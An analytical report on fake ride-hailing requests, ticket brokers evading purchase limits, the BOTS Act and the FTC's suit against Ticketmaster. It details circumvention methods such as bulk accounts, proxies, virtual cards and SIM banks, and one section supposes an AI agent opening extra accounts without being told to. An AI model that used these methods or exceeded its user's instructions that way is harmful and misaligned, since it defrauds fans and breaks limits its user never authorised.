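Some people place false requests as a prank or a protest. One evening in July 2025, about 50 people gathered at a long dead-end street in San Francisco and ordered driverless taxis from Waymo at the same time. Riley Walz, the software engineer who organised the stunt, called it the first "Waymo DDOS", after denial-of-service attacks on websites. KFI AM 640's *Tech Prankster Sends 50 Waymo Cars to San Francisco Dead End* (2025) reported that the cars waited about ten minutes and nobody got in. Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee and eventually stopped all rides within two blocks until morning, according to SFist's *50 Waymos sent to dead-end SF street in prankster's DDoS attack* (2025).

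If everyone paid, the group spent $250, or $5 each. The participants seem to have regarded the evening as entertainment, so the fee deterred nobody. A limit of one car per customer would not have helped either, because each participant was a real person ordering one car. If all 50 cars waited ten minutes, Waymo lost about eight hours of vehicle time, and it bore the whole loss because there were no drivers to share it. Neighbours who wanted a Waymo that night had to walk two blocks or travel another way.

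The stunt described in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered* (Hong, 2026) involved no break-in, and a perfectly secure car would still have driven to the dead end. The article nevertheless presents the stunt as a sign of weak cybersecurity in robotaxis. Waymo could have checked how many cars were heading for one short street and held some back. But a cap on cars per street would also leave people waiting at the end of a big concert, which is what Walz compared the scene to.

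The false registrations for Donald Trump's rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, in June 2020 involved far more people. TikTok users and fans of Korean pop music urged one another to sign up for free tickets and stay at home. Trump's campaign manager, Brad Parscale, announced more than a million ticket requests, but the city's fire department counted just under 6,200 people in an arena with about 19,000 seats. The campaign cancelled an outdoor event for the overflow.

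Each prankster needed only a phone number and a minute or two to register. The fake registrations did not keep supporters out, because the campaign accepted unlimited registrations and admitted people in order of arrival. Parscale said the campaign had already weeded out tens of thousands of false numbers. Many real supporters may have stayed away because of the pandemic, so the fake registrations explain the inflated expectations better than they explain the empty seats.

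In December 2021 the cereal maker Kellogg said it would permanently replace about 1,400 striking workers in the United States. Reddit users called on people to flood its job portal with false applications, and a programmer released a script that filled in the forms automatically. One person running the script could submit many applications, so the campaign depended less on volunteers willing to fill in forms by hand. False applications can bury real applications and waste recruiters' time, though they do not use up the jobs. The strikers approved a new contract later that month, but this is poor evidence that the script worked, because the company was also under pressure from the strike and President Biden had publicly criticised the plan to replace the workers.

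### Why rivals seldom do this openly

Companies have an obvious reason to disrupt their competitors, yet few have been caught doing it. One explanation is that employees are easy to trace. Gett could name the Uber staff who had ordered its cars, and Lyft said some passengers had told its drivers they worked for Uber. Hiring outsiders hides the company's name at first but means more people can leak its instructions, as Uber's contractors did.

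Companies that make fake ride requests risk being sued, although such cases have taken a long time to reach the courts. Ryan Smythe, who drove for both Uber and Lyft, sued Uber on behalf of Lyft drivers, alleging that it had arranged fake ride requests. Uber argued that Smythe's driver contract required private arbitration. The California Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Smythe v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2018), holding that sending a competitor's drivers on "wild goose chases" could not plausibly be called advertising or marketing. The court did not rule on whether the allegations were true. PYMNTS reported that a judge in San Francisco also allowed a suit by the successor of Sidecar, another ride-hailing company, to go forward. The suit accused Uber of secretly booking and cancelling rides on competitors' apps, among other things.

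Disrupting a rival by hand also takes a lot of work and does only modest damage. At $5 each, Lyft's 5,560 cancelled rides would have cost its drivers about $28,000 over ten months. To do much more damage, a company would need hundreds of people willing to take part and keep quiet, unless it could use AI agents instead. A rival can also easily retaliate in kind.

On the other hand, the public may hear of only a small share of cases. Lyft released its figures because CNNMoney asked for them while working on another story. The Waymo stunt stayed out of the news for three months, until Walz posted about it. Platforms have little reason to disclose that strangers can send their drivers to pickups where no one is waiting. A fake order also looks like any other cancellation unless something links it to other fake orders. In the Lyft case, the link was a shared phone number, which a more careful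 attacker would have avoided.

Large companies probably avoid open campaigns of this kind because their staff can be named and their assets are worth suing for. The known cases provide much less evidence about small firms, or about disruption carried out through intermediaries. *Adversarial booking attack for autonomous on-demand mobility services* (Lei and Ukkusuri, 2024) describes the vulnerabilities of centrally controlled ride fleets as "largely understudied", so the lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare.

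## How ticket brokers get around purchase limits

Ticket scalping leaves many more records that outsiders can check than fake ride orders do, because a broker pays for each ticket and then offers it for sale in public. US prosecutors and regulators have described in detail how several brokers bought far more tickets than the purchase limits allowed.

### Wiseguy Tickets

In March 2010, prosecutors in New Jersey announced charges against four men behind Wiseguy Tickets, a California company that bought tickets online and sold them to brokers at a markup. It bought more than 1.5 million tickets and made more than $25 million, or about $17 a ticket, according to the Department of Justice's *Four Indicted in $25 Million Scheme Defrauding and Hacking Ticketmaster* (2010). Three of the men later pleaded guilty.

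Ticket sites at the time made buyers solve a CAPTCHA and blocked IP addresses that seemed to belong to bots. They also sent complicated maths problems to buyers' computers to slow down any machine making many purchases at once. Prosecutors alleged that Wiseguy worked with programmers in Bulgaria to build a network of computers across the United States that looked to the ticket sites like individual customers. These computers reached the site the moment a sale opened and solved the CAPTCHAs faster than any person could, including the audio versions for visually impaired customers. For one Bruce Springsteen concert in July 2008, Wiseguy got nearly half of the 440 floor tickets on public sale.

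Wiseguy's bots could buy tickets faster than fans, but they could exceed the purchase limit only if each additional order seemed to come from someone else. According to E-Commerce Times, prosecutors said the company therefore controlled thousands of email addresses, IP addresses, phone numbers and card accounts.

In 2016 Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, which forbids getting around the controls that enforce a posted ticket limit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, first used the act in 2021, when it alleged that three New York brokers had bought tens of thousands of tickets with automated software, much as Wiseguy had done.

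### Thousands of customers who were one company

The cases of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern accounts and the people who operate them. In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker. According to its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), the company bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in 14 months for nearly $57 million and resold some of them for about $64 million.

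Ticketmaster looked for buyers who exceeded the limit by comparing names, billing addresses, accounts, card numbers and IP addresses. It sometimes also texted a code to the buyer's phone. Each of these checks examines a single trait, and the FTC alleges that Key Investment Group obtained every one of them in bulk:

- It created or bought more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts between November 2020 and January 2024, many of them in invented names.
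- It paid with thousands of card numbers. Some were virtual card numbers, which are extra numbers that a card company issues for an existing account.
- It used proxy services that gave it a changing set of IP addresses.
- It received the text-message codes on hundreds of SIM cards, kept in devices that each hold dozens of cards and collect the codes automatically.

The card companies could see that one customer was behind the thousands of cards Ticketmaster saw. In March 2021, one of Key Investment Group's card issuers warned that it would deactivate the company's accounts if it suspected BOTS Act violations. A year later, an examination of the company's books for one of its banks raised doubts about the thousands of invented Ticketmaster accounts. The FTC alleges that the company carried on as before.

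If a ticket site could ask card issuers whether two card numbers belonged to the same customer, virtual cards would no longer help a broker much. But the issuers would have to share information about honest customers too, including people who use virtual numbers to protect themselves from theft.

In February 2024 someone at Key Investment Group wrote to Ticketmaster under an invented name. The writer admitted buying 61 tickets to a Bad Bunny concert with a six-ticket limit, and asked Ticketmaster to cancel the orders. Key Investment Group had used 19 accounts to buy them. A support agent replied that the limit applied to each account, and that purchases with different accounts and cards were "within the guidelines".

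Ticketmaster's written policy required each account to belong to a different person and forbade using several accounts to exceed a limit. The agent may have been wrong. The company wrote the email after learning that the FTC was investigating it, so it may have wanted a reply to show investigators.

### The hired buyers

In July 2026 the FTC sued Elite Events, a broker in Georgia, which agreed to settle. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) describes hundreds of hired buyers, whom the company called "pullers". Many lived in Egypt or the Philippines.

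A manager chose the concerts and told the pullers when to buy, which seats to look for and how much to pay. The pullers waited in a group chat for instructions and asked for approval before paying. Elite Events gave them cards, proxies and extra accounts. One recruit opened 28 Ticketmaster accounts, and another, who worked from the Philippines, received 20 US IP addresses. Special browsers let one person hold several places in an online queue, each appearing to come from a different location.

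The FTC alleges that Elite Events used more than 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to a Metallica concert at Virginia Tech in May 2025. It paid $50 to $270 for each ticket and resold them for $100 to $400. The company bought 113 of the tickets during the first two days of the sale, which were open only to fan club members and limited each member to four tickets. Reserving early tickets for fans did not keep this broker out, and may have helped it by leaving fewer other buyers in the queue.

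In its recruitment advertisements, Elite Events quoted pay of $400 to $600 in a good week for 80 to 120 tickets, or $5 a ticket, and $100 to $300 in an average week. Actual pay may have been lower. Pullers typically earned a share of the resale profit, so they could spend hours buying tickets to an unpopular concert and earn nothing. They could also lose their reimbursement if they bought tickets against instructions.

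The largest case concerns REPS & Company, a San Diego broker that the Justice Department and the FTC sued in October 2026. The agencies allege that it has spent more than $1.3 billion since 2022 on over 18.5 million tickets to at least 83,500 events, and made at least $120.8 million on high-demand shows (Giacomazzo, 2026, *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert*). Its alleged methods include thousands of accounts, virtual cards, disguised IP addresses and workers in the Philippines. The company also had an internal troubleshooting guide called the "Error Bible".

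*Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes* (Alston, 2026) says the government accuses REPS of using bots. The methods Giacomazzo describes look more like those of Elite Events, though a company of that size could well use bots too.

### Why brokers pay people to do a bot's work

Five dollars a ticket is far more than it costs to run a finished script (almost nothing) or solve a CAPTCHA (a fraction of a cent). If software could still buy tickets as easily as it did for Wiseguy, a broker would have little reason to hire hundreds of people. Bot detection has therefore probably made each purchase more expensive.

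One reason may be that ticket sites now check more than a CAPTCHA. When that was the main obstacle, a worker abroad could solve it in seconds and leave the rest to software. If the site also checks the browser, the address and the phone number, it is easier for one person to make the whole purchase. Elite Events still had trouble avoiding detection. In February 2025, a manager wrote that the company would give proxies to all pullers because accounts were "getting busted".

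Hired buyers can also supply their own names and phone numbers and judge which seats will resell. Brokers may have a legal motive for hiring them too. Key Investment Group argued that the BOTS Act is aimed at software bots and that its own employees buy its tickets, according to VCPOST's *FTC Sues Ticket Broker for Using Fake Accounts* (2025). It also said it used standard internet browsers, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller Key Investment Group, Alleging Illegal Tactics*. Its chief strategic officer, Taylor Kurth, had signed a consent decree with Washington State in 2018 over using software to get around Ticketmaster's controls, so the company knew that such software carried a legal risk.

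The complaints also cover only brokers whom the government investigated. A broker with hundreds of employees leaves evidence such as emails, training notes and job advertisements, while a small firm with very good software might leave much less. The apparent move from software to people could partly reflect a change in which brokers get caught.

A bot test strict enough to reject hired buyers, or pullers, would also reject many fans, so the site has to find out whether two buyers work for the same company. Shared payment cards, similar email addresses and resale listings can help with this, but mouse movements are of little use.

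### What one account earns

The government's figures allow an estimate of what an account is worth to a broker. According to Stereogum's *DOJ Sues Scalper For Illegally Buying 18.5M Tickets* (2026), REPS allegedly used about 1,300 accounts to buy 7,624 tickets to Beyoncé's concert in Kansas City on 1 October 2023, and made $833,323. That comes to about $641 per account. For a Pitbull concert near Syracuse, New York, the following year, it allegedly used 700 accounts and made about $120,000, or about $171 per account.

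The table adds Taylor Swift's 2023 concert in Las Vegas and Bruce Springsteen's 2023 concert in New Jersey, both from the FTC's case against Key Investment Group. Profit means the resale price minus the purchase price for Key Investment Group, and the government's own profit figure for REPS. The last column shows the identity cost at which the broker would have broken even, had it used each account once and paid its buyers $5 a ticket, the rate in Elite Events' advertisements.

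| Concert | Accounts | Tickets | Profit | Per ticket | Per account | Break-even identity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift | 49 | 273 | $119,227 | $437 | $2,433 | $2,405 |
| Beyoncé | 1,300 | 7,624 | $833,323 | $109 | $641 | $612 |
| Pitbull | 700 | 5,430 | $120,000 | $22 | $171 | $133 |
| Bruce Springsteen | 277 | 1,530 | $20,901 | $14 | $75 | $48 |

Accounts actually cost much less. Key Investment Group handed out flyers in Baltimore that offered strangers $5 to open a Ticketmaster account and another $5 to $20 each time the account received a code for an early sale, so an account with one code cost the company $10 to $25. Raising the price from $25 to $50 would have made the Springsteen purchase unprofitable, but the price would have had to rise more than fivefold to stop the Pitbull purchase and about 25-fold to stop the Beyoncé one.

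A ticket site needs a check that costs a broker much more than it costs a fan, so it could not simply charge everyone $612 to open an account. Proof of identity might work, because fans can show their own documents while the broker must find another person willing to lend theirs. It is hard to guess how much the broker would have to pay that person. The $5 in the Baltimore case paid only for a few minutes of work, since the flyers told people to use a generic name and nobody had to put their own name on a ticket.

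The Springsteen figures also suggest that Ticketmaster did not fully enforce its four-ticket limit even for single accounts, since the accounts averaged 5.5 tickets each. At four each, Key Investment Group would have needed 383 accounts instead of 277. At $25 an account, the extra ones would have cost $2,650, or about a fifth of the profit left after paying the buyers.

### Reused accounts and unsold tickets

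Those break-even figures assume that a broker uses each account for only one concert, but brokers keep using an account for as long as it works. A 2018 Ticketmaster slide, which the FTC included in its complaint against Key Investment Group, lists REPS with 1,074 accounts and 102,968 concert tickets, or about 96 tickets per account. Even at eight tickets per concert, the average account would have bought tickets to about 12 concerts.

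Reusing accounts makes a one-time check much weaker. Key Investment Group made 107,265 purchases in 14 months, roughly eight for each of its 13,000 accounts, and averaged 3.5 tickets per purchase. It made $17.62 per ticket, before wages, on a slightly different set of 321,286 tickets that excluded sport. If it paid buyers $5 a ticket, it would have earned about $45 per purchase and about $370 per account.

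A one-time check would therefore have to cost a broker about $370 to make the average account unprofitable, while a check at every purchase would have to cost only $45. Closing a broker's accounts quickly has a similar effect. If each account lasted for just one purchase, an identity cost of $45 would be enough, although the site would sometimes close a fan's account by mistake.

Gains varied widely between concerts. Key Investment Group gained about $1.2 million on 2,280 tickets to Taylor Swift concerts. That equals about a fifth of its gain on the whole set of 321,286 tickets, from less than 1% as many tickets. Most of its other purchases earned very little, and a broker cannot always know in advance which concerts will be profitable.

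Brokers can also lose money on popular concerts. Key Investment Group paid about $150 per ticket on average. At that price, its 1,530 Springsteen tickets would have cost about $230,000, and a fall of just over 8% in resale prices would have wiped out its gain. Adding a second date after brokers had bought their tickets could hurt them more than raising the cost of an account by $25, and it would also benefit fans.

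Resale sites usually take a commission on each sale, which could reduce the profits further. If the FTC's resale total for the 321,286 tickets includes commissions, a rate of about 11% would eliminate the gain. Either the FTC had already subtracted commissions, or the company's ordinary business barely made money. For REPS, the $120.8 million covers only high-demand shows, so it leaves out any losses at other shows.

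### Who pays the markup

The organiser of a sold-out concert receives the original price whether a fan or a broker buys the ticket, so the fans pay the markup. For the Beyoncé concert, the markup averaged at least $109 a ticket, if the government's figures are right. Some of those fans would otherwise have bought from Ticketmaster at the original price, while others would have missed out in the first sale and had a chance to go only because of resale. The $833,323 is therefore mostly a transfer from fans to the broker, and it doesn't include the disappointment of people who could not afford the higher price.

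At REPS's average price of about $70 a ticket, a saboteur would have to spend more than $530,000 to buy 7,624 tickets and leave the seats empty, and so would have good reason to hold the tickets in online carts instead.

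## The BOTS Act and the case against Ticketmaster

The BOTS Act, which Congress passed in December 2016, bans getting around the controls that enforce a concert's ticket purchase limit. It also bans selling tickets that someone obtained that way. The Act does not ban scalping, and under it a broker who keeps to the purchase limit can resell the tickets at any price.

Live Nation's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes both rules. The first bars anyone from circumventing "a security measure, access control system, or other technological control or measure" that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules on the order of purchase. The second bars anyone from selling or offering a ticket obtained that way if they took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. Only the FTC and state attorneys general can enforce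 the Act, so fans who missed out on tickets cannot sue under it.

### Penalties and gains

A court can impose a civil penalty of up to about $53,000 for each violation. Key Investment Group earned an estimated $45 on an average purchase. If each purchase counts as one violation and the broker pays the maximum, a one-in-a-thousand chance of punishment would make the average purchase unprofitable.

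The maximum penalty for Key Investment Group's 107,265 purchases would be about $5.7 billion, which is roughly a thousand times what it made on the tickets and more than any broker could pay. The law requires judges to consider a defendant's ability to pay, and so far the FTC has settled with brokers for what they could afford.

In January 2021, the three New York brokers accepted judgments of about $31 million and paid $3.7 million, or about $25 for each of the more than 150,000 tickets the FTC alleged they had bought. That is more than the $17.62 Key Investment Group made on its average ticket, so the settlements may have taken much of the brokers' profit. But the FTC brought no more cases under the Act for over four years. TheWrap's *Feds Sue Maryland Ticket Reseller Over Price-Gouging Scheme* notes how rarely the government had enforced it.

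That changed after President Trump signed an executive order in March 2025 telling the FTC to enforce the Act rigorously. The cases against Key Investment Group, Ticketmaster, Elite Events and REPS all followed within 19 months.

The FTC alleges that in April 2025, the month after the order, the owners of Elite Events appeared in a CBS Mornings documentary and boasted about their business and their circumvention software. Their 2026 settlement imposes more than $10.7 million in penalties but requires them to pay only $300,000, because they cannot afford the rest. They will owe the full amount if they lied about their finances.

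The complaint covers more than 2,400 events, so the payment is about $125 an event. If Elite Events gained even $50 on each of its 277 Metallica tickets, it made $13,850 on that concert, before paying its buyers. A penalty limited to the money the broker has left is a weak deterrent, because it does not grow with the number of tickets the broker buys.

The settlement's other terms may cost the owners more than the $300,000, because they rule out the way the business worked. The owners can no longer use multiple accounts to get around purchase limits, or pay for tickets with a card in anyone else's name.

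### People who do the work of bots

In its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Key Investment Group repeated its argument that the BOTS Act targets only bots. It also argued, citing material from the FTC's complaint, that Ticketmaster had known about and approved of the company's purchases since at least 2018.

Chief Judge George Russell of the US District Court for the District of Maryland refused to dismiss the case in April 2026. In the *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Russell pointed out that the Act applies to "any person" and that its rules never mention bots, a word that appears only in the Act's acronym. Russell added that the harm to fans could come equally from bots, from the people who program them, or from "individuals who work in concert to recreate what bots otherwise accomplish".

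Senators Marsha Blackburn, who drafted the law, and Ben Ray Luján supported this reading in a brief to the court, saying they had never believed the law covered only bots. A statement by two legislators almost ten years later is weaker evidence than the text, but Russell relied mainly on the text.

In response to the claim that Ticketmaster had approved of the purchases, Russell held that the Act applies no matter how vigorously a ticket seller enforces its limits. Russell left the question of whether Ticketmaster had approved of them for a later stage. A judge considering a motion to dismiss has to assume that the allegations are true, so the court has not found that Key Investment Group did what the FTC alleges.

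The company also raised constitutional objections. It said the Act was too vague to tell people who don't use bots what it prohibits, and it relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim powers of great economic and political importance. Russell thought that ordinary people could understand the rule, and that ticket resale was too narrow a subject for the doctrine to apply.

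Key Investment Group had filed its own constitutional suit in July 2025, before the FTC sued. A federal judge in Maryland first let it continue (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Must Face Ticketers' Challenge To Its BOTS Act Case*). In June 2026 the judge reversed that decision and dismissed the suit because the brokers could make the same arguments in the FTC's case (Koenig, 2026, *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case*). An appeals court may eventually have to decide those arguments. Until then, Russell's reading does not bind judges elsewhere.

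### Tickets bought by AI agents

The BOTS Act bans circumvention rather than bots themselves, so a court does not need to decide whether an AI agent is a bot. A broker whose agent opens accounts in invented names and hides behind proxies has done much the same as Key Investment Group allegedly did using employees.

An agent is not a person in law, so liability would fall on its user. That is clear when a broker tells the agent to use 50 accounts, but less clear when someone asks for 20 tickets to a concert with a limit of four and the agent opens extra accounts without being told to. The first rule does not mention intent, but a civil penalty requires actual knowledge or knowledge implied by the circumstances. The user might therefore face a court order but no penalty. Reselling the tickets would be riskier, because the second rule covers sellers who had the ability to control the circumvention.

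The Act could apply even to a fan who wants only two tickets. According to Live Nation's motion, a Senate report on the bill gave CAPTCHAs and virtual queues as examples of the controls the bill protects. A fan whose AI agent solves a CAPTCHA has arguably circumvented one of these controls, even without exceeding the ticket limit. The risk to ordinary fans is probably small, because the known cases all concern brokers who bought in bulk.

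However, the Act covers only tickets to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. A bot or an agent does not violate it by buying every games console in a shop or by holding airline seats.

It is less clear whether the Act covers someone who holds concert tickets in online carts and never pays. The first rule does not require a purchase, so using false accounts to tie up the tickets might violate it. But the controls it protects enforce limits on purchases, and Live Nation reads the rule as covering only people who acquire tickets. A hundred volunteers who each held four tickets through their own accounts would almost certainly not violate the Act, since they would not have circumvented anything. Even if the Act applied, a saboteur abroad with no assets in the United States would have little to fear from a civil penalty.

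### The allegations against Ticketmaster

The FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, the concert promoter Live Nation, in September 2025. They allege that Ticketmaster knew brokers were breaking ticket limits and made money by letting them resell the tickets on its site. *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026) reports that, according to the suit, Ticketmaster collected $3.7 billion in resale fees from 2019 to 2024. Some of those fees probably came from tickets resold by fans who could not go, so the figure is better read as a ceiling on the resale fees from brokers who broke the limits.

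The FTC cites an internal review in which Ticketmaster found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets to 2,594 events. That is about 1,270 accounts per broker and 39 tickets per account. If the FTC is right, Ticketmaster knew which accounts belonged to five of its biggest buyers.

Ticketmaster offers brokers a program called TradeDesk, which gathers tickets from many accounts into one place so that a broker can manage their resale. This lets Ticketmaster see which accounts each broker uses. The FTC says that Ticketmaster could use this information to identify brokers who exceeded the limits, and quotes a senior executive's email saying that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy".

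According to the FTC, Ticketmaster also decided in 2021 not to use an outside company to verify buyers' identities because the method was "too effective". The agency says internal documents show that Ticketmaster rejected such measures to protect its revenue. The phrase is damaging, but it could also mean that the check would turn away honest fans, for example because their documents do not match their account. The trial should show which meaning the writer intended.

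### Live Nation's replies

Live Nation denies breaking the law. In its motion to dismiss, it argued that the BOTS Act exists to help ticket companies fight scalpers, and that the FTC had never suggested the Act could apply to a ticket company. It made three main arguments about the second rule.

- Ticketmaster does not sell resale tickets. The fan or broker who owns the ticket sells it, and Ticketmaster only provides the marketplace. Courts have taken a similar view of StubHub, eBay and Amazon in other disputes.
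- The FTC had not shown that anyone obtained a particular ticket by getting around a particular technological control. A purchase limit is a policy, and breaking it is not the same as defeating the technology that enforces it.
- Knowing that some brokers have many accounts is different from knowing that someone obtained a particular ticket illegally.

The first argument seems the strongest, because the second rule depends on the words "sell or offer to sell". The FTC answers that Ticketmaster adds its own fees and markups to resale tickets, which makes it look more like a seller than a site that only lists tickets would. The third argument is weaker if TradeDesk works as the FTC describes, because Ticketmaster could then see which accounts a broker had used to buy which tickets.

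Live Nation also said that much of the alleged conduct took place between 2018 and 2022, too early for the Act's three-year time limit. That would include the 2021 decision on identity checks. The company argued that even if the claim went ahead, it should not face civil penalties, because it had no reason to think the Act applied to it. It also argued that the states could not join the FTC's claim under the Act.

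The FTC also brought two claims that do not depend on the BOTS Act. It accuses Ticketmaster of hiding fees of up to 44% of the ticket price until the end of checkout, and of deceiving artists and fans by advertising ticket limits that brokers routinely exceeded. Live Nation replied that it has shown full prices since a federal rule took effect in May 2025, and that its earlier displays were lawful. It said its statements about the limits were neither false nor important to buyers' decisions.

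The motion describes brokers who open many accounts "to buy more tickets without exceeding the per-account ticket limit". The support agent told Key Investment Group something similar in 2024. But a fan who read "limit four" would probably not have guessed that a broker with a thousand accounts could buy four tickets on each.

The company's formal answer of October 2026 added 16 defences, including that independent scalpers caused any harm. Ticketmaster says it has spent more than $1 billion fighting scalping since 2010, blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025, and lobbied for the BOTS Act (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). These figures do not address the FTC's main allegation. An "attempt" could be as little as one page request, and a count of blocked bots leaves out people who buy by hand through thousands of accounts.

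Live Nation warned that the suit could make scalping worse. A ticket company with no purchase limits and no defences cannot be liable under the Act, so other companies might drop theirs to avoid being sued. They might also close their resale sites and push fans towards less reliable sellers. The argument has some merit, because the Act protects only controls that a company has chosen to use. But Live Nation also says that event organisers set the limits, so Ticketmaster could not abolish them on its own. Ticketmaster could also reduce its risk by refusing to list tickets from brokers it knows have exceeded the limits.

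### The state of the case

*Live Nation Fights Uphill To Nix FTC Suit Over Ticket Scalping* (Kim, 2026) reported that Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong leaned against dismissing the case at a hearing in February 2026. The FTC later sent her the April ruling in the Key Investment Group case as support. Live Nation replied that the ruling helped its own side, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company's bid*.

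Both sides could use it. Russell treated Ticketmaster as the company whose security measures the brokers had evaded, as Live Nation does. But the FTC could weaken its case against Ticketmaster if it proved that the company had really given brokers permission to use thousands of accounts. The brokers might then not have circumvented anything, and there would be no illegally obtained tickets for Ticketmaster to sell. The FTC therefore has to show that the controls were real and that Ticketmaster knew brokers were getting past them.

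On 28 September 2026, Judge Frimpong refused to dismiss the FTC's suit. *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Ticketmaster called the suit "misguided" and said it would fail. The ruling lets the FTC demand internal records, but it does not establish that Ticketmaster broke the law.

Live Nation cut its defences to 12 in an amended answer on 29 October. On 19 November the FTC and the states asked Frimpong to strike out ten of them. The FTC has proposed a trial in April 2028, and Live Nation has asked for October 2028.

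The parties have not settled this suit. Stereogum confused it with the Justice Department's antitrust case when it wrote that President Trump had arranged a settlement. The antitrust settlement dates from March 2026 and still needs a judge's approval.

### When a platform profits from scalping

The suit raises the problem that a ticket company may earn more when its purchase limits fail. Better bot detection cannot solve this. In a hypothetical example, a $100 ticket carries a $15 fee when first sold and another $45 in fees when resold for $150. Ticketmaster earns $15 if a fan buys the ticket and uses it, but $60 if a broker buys it and resells it on Ticketmaster. The FTC alleges that Ticketmaster does collect fees on both sales.

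In this example, an identity check that kept the broker out of the first sale would cost Ticketmaster $45 plus the price of the check. Refusing to list the broker's tickets would cost the same $45 but might not help fans, because the broker could sell elsewhere. According to Alston, REPS allegedly resold tickets through StubHub, SeatGeek and Vivid Seats. The identity check is therefore the defence that would help fans most, but Ticketmaster has a financial reason not to want it.

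Brokers also help the company by buying tickets to concerts that might not sell out and bearing the loss if they can't resell them. Event organisers benefit from this too, so they may not press Ticketmaster very hard to keep brokers out.

Ticketmaster still has good reason to spend money on blocking bots, even if it tolerates brokers who buy by hand, because bots slow down its site and anger fans. But its $1 billion in security spending since 2010 averages only a little over $60 million a year, while resale fees brought in about $600 million a year between 2019 and 2024.

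In a more competitive market, artists who cared about fair access could take their concerts to a stricter ticket company. This is difficult if, as the FTC says, Ticketmaster handles ticketing for about 80% or more of major concert venues. In the separate antitrust case, a jury found in April 2026 that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised this market. Live Nation has asked the judge to set the verdict aside.

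Making the platform liable could change its incentives more than suing brokers does. Live Nation can afford a much larger penalty than Elite Events, and it can act against thousands of accounts at once. In the example above, an expected penalty of more than $45 a ticket would make the broker's resale unprofitable for Ticketmaster.

Ticketmaster has no such conflict of interest over tickets that someone holds and never buys, because it earns nothing from them.

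## Scalping of consoles and memory chips, and the move to lotteries

The BOTS Act covers only event tickets, so it doesn't help shops that sell games consoles or computer parts. When those goods ran short, shops could either try to detect bots or sell in a way that gave fast buyers no advantage.

### Consoles and graphics cards

Nvidia released the RTX 3080 graphics card in September 2020 at $699, and its online shop sold out almost immediately. The company apologised, blamed bots and cancelled hundreds of suspicious orders by hand. Two months later Sony began selling the PlayStation 5 for $499, and resellers were soon asking about $1,000. Walmart said it blocked more than 20 million bot attempts in the first half-hour of one PlayStation sale that November, though this count is as hard to interpret as Ticketmaster's.

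Chip factories could not keep up with demand during the pandemic, and cryptocurrency miners bought many graphics cards for their own use, so there would have been a shortage even without scalpers. If a shop received 1,000 consoles, about 1,000 households would eventually get one with or without a reseller, but the reseller affected which households got them and how much they paid. At a markup of $500 per console, buyers would pay resellers an extra $500,000, none of which would go to Sony or the shop.

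### Where the six-to-one figure comes from

Computer memory ran short in 2026 because manufacturers had moved production to memory for AI data centres, leaving fewer DDR5 kits for home computers. In August, BGR's *Researchers Claim That Scalper Bots Are Taking Over 90% Of Traffic* reported that scalper bots had outnumbered "legitimate" customers six to one in March.

DataDome, which sells bot protection, counted requests for DDR5 product pages on a few shopping sites that were already under repeated attack. Bad bots made almost six times as many requests as legitimate traffic did, according to its *Scarcity in DDR5 RAM Fueled by AI Demand Sparks Massive Scalping Surge* (2026). The legitimate traffic included harmless bots as well as people, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI memory gold rush sparks high-speed bot assault on DDR5 inventory* (2026). DataDome published the study on 2 March, so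 nearly all of this traffic must have come before March.

A ratio of page requests is a poor measure of the number of buyers, because one program can make a huge number of requests. In a sample hour from one campaign, DataDome counted about 50,000 requests for 91 listings, or one check of each listing every 6.5 seconds. If a typical shopper looks at ten pages, 5,000 shoppers would produce the same traffic. The program opened one page per visit and never touched the shopping cart, so it was watching stock rather than buying it. Another program or a person may have bought what it found, but DataDome doesn't report how many memory kits bots bought.

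Bots also checked the prices of industrial memory and of the sockets that hold memory modules. DataDome concludes that scalping now affects the whole supply chain, but a business comparing component prices would have produced similar traffic.

BGR adds that the ratio later reached ten to one, but this was at a single retailer, where bots made up 91% of traffic to memory listings over two weeks, according to Digital Citizen's *RAM Scalper Bots Reportedly Make Up 91% of Traffic*. Radware's *When Bad Bots Nearly Outnumber Human Shoppers* reported that bad bots made up 43% of traffic to its retail clients between Thanksgiving and Cyber Monday 2025, and human shoppers 46%. Memory therefore seems to have attracted far more bots than ordinary goods do. The size of the difference is uncertain, because Radware also sells bot protection, has different clients and may define a bad bot differently. Fortune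 (2026) reported that the industry has no standard way to measure bot traffic.

### Why a low price rewards speed

Suppose a shop has 100 memory kits at $200 each, and more than 100 people would pay $350. Anyone who gets a kit can make $150 by reselling it. If the shop sells to whoever comes first, a reseller who is one second faster than everyone else can buy all 100 kits and make $15,000. A second reseller then has reason to pay for faster software, and the first has reason to do the same. Between them they could spend nearly $15,000 on speed without adding to the supply of kits.

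Economists call this rent-seeking, and it is much older than bots. *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets* (Bhave and Budish, 2017) describes Charles Dickens's readings in New York, where $2 tickets reportedly resold for as much as $20 and a boy received $30 in gold for a good place in the queue. A person can stand in only one queue, which kept such resale fairly small. According to the paper, resellers handled about 5% of tickets in the summer of 2004, and Ticketmaster later put the share at 20%.

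Restocking at unannounced times does not help ordinary buyers, because a program that checks every few seconds will find the new stock long before they do (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019, *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems*).

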